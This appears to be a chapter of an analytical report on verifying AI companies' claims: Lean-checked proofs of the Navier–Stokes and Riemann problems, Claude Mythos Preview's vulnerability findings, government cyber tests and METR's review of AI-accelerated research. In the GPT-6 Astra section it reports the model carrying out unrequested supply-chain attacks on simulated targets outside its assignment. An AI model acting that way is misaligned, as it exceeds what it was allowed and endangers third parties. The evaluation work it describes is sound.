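OpenAI had written those proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that in Lean, a large program translates what the author wrote into elementary logical steps, and a much smaller one, the kernel, checks them one by one. Human review is slow. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and after four years twelve referees would say only that they were 99% sure the proof was correct.

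Lean is unusually well suited to checking claims from secretive companies, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. A company can keep its model private and still let outsiders check the proof completely, whereas a benchmark score measures the model itself, so repeating the test requires access to it.

The check has weak points, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London based four questions on them for anyone who claims a proof in Lean. He asked whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

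In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits found that Lean could give two answers to one odd request, to copy a single character from an absurdly distant position in a text. By Lean's logical definition the result was empty, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Together these imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the firm could write a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's kernel was not at fault, because the trick depends on trusting the compiled program, and Lean reports that trust as an extra assumption when a user asks what a proof relies on.

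Checking the statement is harder to automate. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a careless author could prove something that looks important but is true only because of this rule. Only people who understand the mathematics can rule that out.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI told reporters on a call that an unreleased system had proved that it can break down. Stan (2026) complained in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that there was nothing to examine. But OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a post dated the same day, linked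 to a paper and a Lean proof, so the public had to rely on the company's word for a day at most.

OpenAI says that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours and that another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said that members of the Lean community had since run the proof through checkers they built themselves, and it passed. His interview in Superinteressante, *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, also notes that mathematicians were still debating whether the theorem answers the original question. Specialists who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned little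 from it. By late November, the institute had not formally recognised it. The claim that OpenAI's system produced a valid proof is confirmed, but its official acceptance as a solution to the prize problem remains open.

Much of the anger concerned where the ideas came from. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been nearing a solution with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's own Codex. OpenAI says it started work on the problem on 1 September after hearing rumours that the pair had solved a related one. Buckmaster said the company's proof followed the route he and Alpöge had been taking, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The two men alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Checking the proof can't settle this,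 because a proof can be valid even if its ideas were borrowed. OpenAI's logs might settle it, but outsiders haven't seen them. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result of their own.

### The 722 manuscripts

Later in September, OpenAI said that one of its internal models had settled "more than 100" long-standing problems from most branches of mathematics, but did not name the problems. Mathematicians complained that there was nothing to verify, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

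On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It withdrew three of them the next day. One had a wrong plus or minus sign, and the other two depended on that manuscript, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, mostly to repair proofs or correct claims. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have started with the computer-checked manuscripts.

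By the end of November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the rest to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that might be serious. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 had Lean proofs. September's claim of "more than 100" would then hold even if a third of those had not been long-standing open problems. This is plausible after the Erdős episode, and some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. The claim is partly confirmed and may well be fully confirmed later.

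Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. That is about one published family of manuscripts for every 11 problems. Without the total, readers could not have told how selective the published set was. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to publish the failed problems too, since a list of them would show what the model can't do.

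Claims about how the model worked are much harder to check than the proofs, and they remain unconfirmed. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. It did not publish the prompts, and Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until other people could use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

### A valid proof of a different theorem

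On 26 October, OpenAI claimed another advance, this time on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the modern account of the nuclear forces. The company said in a press release that the work included a proof that the pure form of the theory exists, which is part of another Millennium problem. A group of physicists helping to present the result then released Lean code and an assessment of it.

Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proved something weaker than the press release suggested. The official description of the problem explicitly rules out proving only a "weak" kind of existence without further properties, such as a minimum mass for the theory's particles. Woit read OpenAI's proof as establishing only this weak existence, with nothing comparable to those properties. He is a long-standing critic of hype in physics, but his argument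 rests on a published sentence that anyone can look up. Rerunning the code wouldn't resolve his objection, because he doesn't dispute that it works.

He also complained that the group had published nothing to support the press release's broader claim about the theory of the strong nuclear force and extensions of the Standard Model of particle physics, so at that point the claim still rested on unseen evidence.

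### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at certain known points and at points whose real part is exactly ½. The function's behaviour is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Anthropic's Claude had found a proof. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean code.

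It took volunteers a day to certify the proof. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they answered Buzzard's questions in turn:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had vetted it. Alpöge hadn't written it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
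- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

This evidence is strong because the checks were independent. A bug in one kernel could let a false proof through, but separately written kernels are unlikely to share it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the Trail of Bits trick (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein, 2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, and it passed six kernels the next day.

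The claim that Alpöge had a valid proof is therefore confirmed, as firmly as anything in this history. The proof also confirms one of OpenAI's October claims, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, because this follows immediately from the Riemann hypothesis, whether or not OpenAI's own argument is sound.

Recognition and understanding will take longer. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers still relies on 13 hypotheses that it takes from the Lean code or leaves unproved. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University accepted that the proof was true but said he didn't understand it yet, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic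 worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* relays a comment by Brian Conrad of Stanford University that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

The proof is also weak evidence of what Claude can do. Alpöge didn't say in his note which version he had used. Daily Sabah, citing Axios, reports that it was an unreleased one, and that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear their companies' unreleased models. Alpöge wrote that he had steered Claude towards the first idea and that it had "far outpaced" him near the end. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Until other people can try the same model, they can't tell how much an ordinary user could achieve with it, so it remains unclear how well Claude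 can work alone.

Inside knowledge had been of little help in predicting this result. In August, Anthropic said it was working on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude but didn't expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof. Tao, who was outside the company, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Anthropic's forecast was only about those methods, though, and it isn't clear that the final proof used them.

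### Credit disputes outside mathematics

Disputes over credit can also arise in laboratory science, where Lean can't check the result. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new system of enzymes, which are molecules, mostly proteins, that speed up chemical reactions in living things. A university research group replies that it was already studying the system and had shared its findings with the model.

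The group's complaint would support the scientific result, since the group would have its own evidence and no wish to flatter the company. The dispute would be only about credit. "Helped to discover" could mean anything from suggesting the central idea to tidying up someone else's. If the researchers' findings were already in the conversation, the model's repeating them would not be evidence that it had discovered them, just as LaMDA's agreeing with Lemoine was not evidence that it was sentient.

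The group's dated laboratory records could show what it knew and when, and the full conversations could show what the model added. Someone could also rerun the same version of the model with only the papers that were public beforehand, without the group's findings, and see how far it got. It would have to be the same version because the training data for later ones might include the discovery.

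## Claude Mythos Preview, checked by outside testers and software maintainers (2026)

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not offer to the public because of its skill at attacking software. The most convincing evidence that a model can break into computers is a list of flaws that nobody has repaired yet, but publishing that list would help attackers.

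### What Anthropic claimed and what it showed

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview had found high-severity vulnerabilities by the thousand, and that no major operating system or web browser was free of them. It concluded that AI models could now outperform all but the most skilled people at this work. It also predicted that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would use them carelessly, and that the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

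Anthropic gave the model to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and seven other organisations joined at the start, and more than 40 others received access to check software they build or maintain. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. In June it added about 150 organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

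The public could inspect more evidence than when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described several flaws that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a stranger crash a machine remotely. Another, 17 years old, gave an attacker complete control of some servers running FreeBSD. Any competent programmer could confirm that these flaws had been real by comparing the old code with the repair.

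Carlini and his colleagues, all at Anthropic, also reported that the model found flaws in Linux that an attacker could reach over a network, but that it hadn't managed to exploit any of them after several thousand scans. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. They warned that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight.

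Outsiders could see almost nothing else, because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and security researchers normally give a developer time to make a repair before they publish. Nobody outside could examine the browser exploits, for example. Even for the published flaws, outsiders had to trust Anthropic about which model had found them and how much help it had received. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) questioned whether Mythos Preview had found the FreeBSD flaw, but was revised after Carlini wrote to confirm that it had.

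Anthropic's clearest evidence of a jump in ability was a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone could not have taken over a real user's machine.

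### Proving later that a hidden file existed

Anthropic also published cryptographic commitments, which would let it prove later that it had held certain files on 7 April. They work like this:

1. Anthropic saves a report of a flaw, or an exploit for it, as a file.
2. It runs the file through SHA-3, a public formula known as a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. The version of SHA-3 that Anthropic used in April gives 56 characters.
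3. It publishes the string, called a hash, and keeps the file secret.
4. Once the developer has fixed the flaw, Anthropic publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the file through SHA-3. If the result matches the hash from April, Anthropic must have had exactly that file in April.

Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the file. If the file contained only the name of a browser, a reader could still identify it by hashing the name of every browser and looking for a match, but a long technical report is too hard to guess. To cheat, Anthropic would have needed to prepare two different files with the same hash, and finding such a pair by trial and error would take around 5 × 10³³ attempts.

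A matching hash proves only that the file existed. Carlini and colleagues concede that the files could be empty, and readers can't check until they are opened. A dishonest speaker could also seal a hundred files and later open only the impressive ones. Anthropic made that harder by listing 15 hashes, labelling each with the kind of flaw it concerned, and promising to open every file. The deadline for each was 135 days after Anthropic told the developer about the flaw, which would be 20 August for a flaw reported on 7 April. In mid-July the post still showed 15 hashes and none of the files.

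Since May, Anthropic has kept a much larger ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. When it reveals a finding, it normally publishes the file too, and *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how to check it. The dates are less reliable than the hashes because Anthropic takes each "date committed" from its own records, and it may be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Garrity (2026) points out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger had received only two bulk updates in its first few months. A hash can prove possession only from the day outsiders first saw it, so anyone verifying the dates needs saved earlier copies of the ledger.

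### Motive and access

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that withholding the model suited Anthropic's "safety first" image while preventing experts from validating its claims. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, wrote in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the model was probably not as bad as Anthropic suggested. He relayed a friend's view that outsiders could not tell justified panic from advertising. He still credited Anthropic with some restraint, and argued mainly that governments should oversee releases so that the public doesn't depend on individual chief executives.

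People usually answer the charge of marketing by saying that the company was giving up money. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, argued that a company must have a good reason to keep its most powerful model from paying customers. Anthropic did give up revenue, but less than it seems, because it planned to charge partners once their free credits ran out, and the publicity could attract customers for its other models. Giving up revenue also shows at most that Anthropic believed its own claims.

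Khlaaf's point about access is stronger, because the danger of publishing unrepaired flaws is a poor reason to let nobody test the model. But Anthropic did give some outsiders access. A British government institute tested the model that month, and dozens of organisations could use it to search their own software for flaws. Henry Ajder, who was quoted alongside Khlaaf, thought the claims were substantial and did not see "security theatre". Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

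Anthropic initially required the partners to keep their discoveries confidential, and relented after critics warned that this left smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Tech Brew reports that an Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality. Either way, the terms limited what the people best placed to contradict Anthropic could say in public.

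### The simulated network attack

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, which test one hacking skill at a time. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

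The network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it, much of the usual defensive software was missing, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given a way in, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

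In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models. If the models were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer version of Mythos Preview also solved the industrial simulation.

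The institute's results, the best independent evidence for Anthropic's interpretation, partly confirm it. They show that the model can carry out long attacks without help and was ahead of earlier models in April, but they leave open whether it can outdo all but the best human attackers, who have to get past defenders.

### What software maintainers found

Maintainers, who keep a program working, can check a security report by reading their own code. A false report wastes their time, so they have little reason to judge reports leniently. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that a few months earlier, open-source projects knew AI-written security reports mostly as "unwanted slop".

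Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in version 150 of the browser. Its engineers rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to a summary on daily.dev. They had found less than a tenth as many for version 148 using Opus 4.6. Some of the increase may be due to the work of Mozilla's engineers, who had also been developing the system that ran many copies of the model in parallel and sorted the results.

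On the day of the announcement, Amazon warned customers in AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) about a flaw in Firecracker, a program that keeps different customers' work separate on shared computers. Anthropic's ledger lists the same flaw, so the warning is another confirmation. Amazon was a launch partner, so it wasn't neutral, but it is unlikely to have warned its own customers about a flaw that didn't exist.

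The results were much worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Garrity reports that its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug with no security consequences, and one was a vulnerability. Five findings are too few to estimate the overall rate reliably, but they are a reason not to judge the model by Firefox alone.

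Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux developer who had complained about AI slop, said that the reports had suddenly become good. The Decoder quotes him as saying, "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched." His account supports Anthropic's view of where AI was heading. It also suggests that models already on sale caused part of the change, because hardly anyone outside Anthropic had Mythos Preview at the time.

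### How many findings were real, and how serious

*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, objected that Anthropic had shown a "highlight reel" without saying how often the model raised false alarms. Khlaaf had made the same complaint. The objection had a partial answer for the flaws that Anthropic emphasised in April. Most involved a program misusing the computer's memory, which a standard tool can detect as it happens, so a person doesn't have to rely on the model's report. No such tool exists for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in.

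Better figures came later, on a public dashboard where Anthropic (2026) counts the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. On 2 November it showed:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
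| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. Anthropic had engaged them, but they had to reproduce each flaw, which is a fairly demanding check. The rate is still generous, because it counts flaws already reported and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix. It may not hold for findings the firms haven't seen, since Anthropic sends them the apparently serious ones first. Maintainers received 5,087 findings, 3,225 of them without this review.

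The claim is weaker on severity. In April, Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic extrapolated from this to thousands of serious flaws, and Tom's Hardware objected that 198 reviews were too few. A random sample of that size would have been enough, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, but Anthropic had not chosen the reports at random, so the result might not apply to the rest.

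A larger review soon gave a lower figure. In the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4%, or 1,094, as high or critical. The dashboard's November chart shows 88% exact agreement on severity, but it covers only findings that had reached the ledger, which excludes many that reviewers had rejected or Anthropic had set aside. Even in that favourable group, the firms agreed with only 170 of the 302 "critical" ratings.

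Maintainers were harsher still. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, compared the ratings on the ledger in late summer. The model had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic says maintainers apply project-specific rules that the model doesn't have access to. That may account for much of the gap, but a maintainer's judgment of whether an attacker could reach a piece of code is usually more reliable than a model's.

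Another of Garrity's arguments is weaker. He counted 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones, and therefore doubted Anthropic's rate of true findings. But Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits the report, because the edited file has a new hash. The number of withdrawals therefore doesn't measure false alarms. Garrity was still right to be uneasy about the bookkeeping. At the time, the dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, more than twice as many as the ledger. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates.

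The small number of repairs has also raised suspicion. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for refusing to release details. Anthropic had already said in its own update that most of the 90 days it allows for repairs still lay ahead and that volunteers were overwhelmed, some of whom had asked it to slow down. It also gave an average repair time of two weeks, but that average can include only flaws that have already been fixed, so it makes repairs look faster than they are.

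By November maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The first of Anthropic's explanations no longer applies to the oldest reports. The second probably does, since for most of these flaws either an outside firm has reproduced the problem or a maintainer has at least responded. Slow repair is weak evidence that a flaw is imaginary, but it limits how much the programme has protected anyone. When Mozilla announced its results, Schneier (2026) agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and deliver the fixes to users quickly. Unlike Mozilla, a volunteer with hundreds of unread reports often can't do this.

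The claim that the model had found thousands of flaws is confirmed. The claim that thousands of them were high-severity is partly confirmed. Outside reviewers had verified more than a thousand by May, and Anthropic says partners found over ten thousand in their own software, but the public can't check most of those. The claim that the model found flaws in every major operating system and browser is unresolved. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it can confirm flaws in Linux and FreeBSD but not in Windows.

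### Whether it took Mythos to find them

Khlaaf had also objected that Anthropic offered no comparison with existing security tools. Anthropic's closest answer was an example from FFmpeg, a video-processing program. Automated testing tools had run one faulty line of its code five million times without catching the flaw, which Mythos Preview then found. This is one striking case, but a fair comparison would give each method the same programs and budget.

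The security company AISLE gave eight other models, some of them small and cheap, the code that contained the FreeBSD flaw. All eight spotted it, which flyingpenguin cites as proof that the ability is widely available. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, while Mythos Preview had to find it among hundreds of files.

The difference matters because a model that is good at recognising flaws may also report flaws that don't exist. As with the detectors for GPT-2's text, most warnings can be false when real cases are rare. Suppose 5 of a program's 10,000 short sections of code contain serious flaws. A model that flags all 5, but also wrongly flags 10% of the others, will be right in only about one warning in 200. Schneier on Security describes independent research in which models that caught nearly every real flaw also reported plausible but false ones in code that was already correct.

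AISLE's test also covered only finding flaws. Anthropic was most worried that the model could turn flaws into complete attacks, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Another security firm had partly reproduced this ability too, by using Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but note that Opus needed human guidance and Mythos Preview did not. Together, the reproductions make it doubtful that Mythos Preview was far better than other models at finding flaws, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that it needed less help to exploit them.

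### The release with safeguards in June

Anthropic said in April that it didn't plan to release Mythos Preview, but eventually wanted to offer models of the same class with safeguards that detect and block dangerous requests. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June, 18 days later, it introduced Claude Fable 5, a model of that class with safeguards for general use. It kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners, according to the release history in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

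The danger had not disappeared after nine weeks, since access to Mythos 5 remained restricted. In October, Anthropic was still requiring security professionals to apply for reduced blocking, in three tiers. This fits its original reasoning better than it fits a publicity stunt that had served its purpose. A sceptic could still argue from the quick release that the danger was never very serious. The release does make it harder to believe that the April model was beyond safe handling, but Anthropic never claimed that it was.

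The timing is harder to explain by safety alone. Anthropic may have finished its safeguards in those 18 days, or competition may have influenced its decision. OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.5 to the public with its own safeguards, and that model had matched Mythos Preview's April result on the institute's simulated attack. Once customers could get similar abilities elsewhere, Anthropic stood to lose more business by withholding them, while doing less to protect the world. Only the company's internal records could show which consideration mattered most.

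The forecast that such abilities would soon spread to other developers also came true with GPT-5.5. The forecast of severe harm is not testable for Mythos Preview, because nobody released it without safeguards. Fable 5 doesn't provide the kind of test that the full release of GPT-2 provided for OpenAI's forecast. If Fable 5's users do little damage, that could be because the safeguards work or because the danger was always small.

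### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a more guarded appeal on 7 August 2026, when it said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest on its scale. A model at that level can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's wording was so cautious that hardly any test could have contradicted it. On 1 September the company stated firmly that Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later it began a limited release of a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

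The AI Security Institute tested Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment by tampering with software those targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs.

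This supports OpenAI's decision to be careful, but it doesn't quite test the designation. The rate depends on how often the model attempts an attack as well as on its skill, so a very capable model that stayed within its assignment would score zero. The targets were also simulated, while the designation concerns real, well-defended systems. Whether the designation is correct remains open, although outsiders now have better grounds for taking it seriously than they had in August.

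## Outside evaluators given access to internal data

The AI Security Institute could test Mythos Preview and Astra by running them. Other claims are about a company's work more than any one model, and outsiders can't check those by running a model. For example, Anthropic says that Claude increasingly helps it develop newer versions of Claude. The evidence is in Anthropic's training records, how its staff spend their time, and the scores of models it hasn't released. An outsider can check the claim only by going into the company, reading the records and reporting back.

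Independent evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test models or review internal data. The public still doesn't see the evidence and has to rely on the evaluator's account, but the evaluator should have less reason than the developer to exaggerate or reassure. How far its account can be trusted depends on what it saw, what it could publish and how much it needs the developer's goodwill.

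The main example is an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR had spent eleven weeks trying to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speed-up could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems speeds up work on the next. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow. He added that outsiders find it hard to judge that pace because most of the research happens inside the leading companies.

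### What METR could see

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the report's list of the material Anthropic gave them. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers, and figures for the computing power used in training. It also covers how efficiently the models learned, how many people worked on what, how much code they wrote, and how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents. METR read internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own, and interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff.

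Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR's team, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR considered them the company's best-informed people on measuring the speed-up, and their help made it unlikely that METR would badly misread a figure. But METR may not have seen everything that mattered, because Anthropic turned down a small number of requests as too sensitive and the interviews left out some topics for the same reason. METR was there by invitation, so it couldn't demand records.

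METR took no payment. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

### How METR measured the speed-up

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because good models eventually get nearly every question right. METR therefore used an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's own version of one that Epoch AI publishes. Epoch's index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a number α for how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is then

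score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit better should score 73%, two units better 88% and three units better 95%. So the step from 88% to 95% represents the same gain in capability as the step from 50% to 73%. No model needs to take every test. As long as the sets of tests overlap, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores, and newer, harder benchmarks can extend the scale upwards.

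The speed-up is the ratio of two slopes on that scale. If the index had risen by 10 points a year until October 2025 and 19 points a year after that, the speed-up would be 1.9. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 for Anthropic's models, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the last year as in the two years before it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Because the confidence interval starts well above 1, random scatter in the scores is unlikely to explain the change.

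The interval can't account for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. METR's overall judgement was less precise than its statistics. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covered only "well-specified" tasks, which leaves out much of what a company's senior staff do. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that a program or a language model can grade well-specified tasks, as opposed to messy ones that are harder to define.

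uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, gives other reasons why the figure might be wrong. Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. In the invented example, if 13 points a year had been a more normal pace than 10, the speed-up would be about 1.5. In the other direction, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had at times understated how fast models' effects in the real world were growing.

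METR's access to unreleased Anthropic models changed its result. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could have seen a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration became clear once METR added the unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October, under code names that METR understood to be different from Anthropic's own. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5 (a system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks). METR's figure was higher because it included the new models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

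Part of the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 therefore depends on a few scores that Anthropic measured on unreleased models and outsiders can't repeat. Others can run the tests if Anthropic releases the same versions of those models, which OpenAI did not do with o3. The case for a lasting change of pace, rather than a single jump at Mythos Preview, also depends on these models. METR's reading of their scores confirms the claim that Anthropic's benchmark progress has sped up, though the exact factor is quite uncertain.

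### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Models trained with more computing power are generally better, so faster growth in computing power is often suspected of causing a faster pace. METR said it was confident that the computing power used for training had not grown faster than before, so that couldn't explain the change. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace had doubled, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI.

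Even if training compute did not cause the trend to bend, showing that AI was the main cause requires ruling out other explanations. Anthropic might have hired more researchers or found a training method that worked unusually well. METR could weigh such causes because it had records of headcount and of which staff had contributed to which advances. It concluded that these causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI's share grew later. The date on which the trend bends is therefore poor evidence about AI, because other factors accounted for much of the change at that point.

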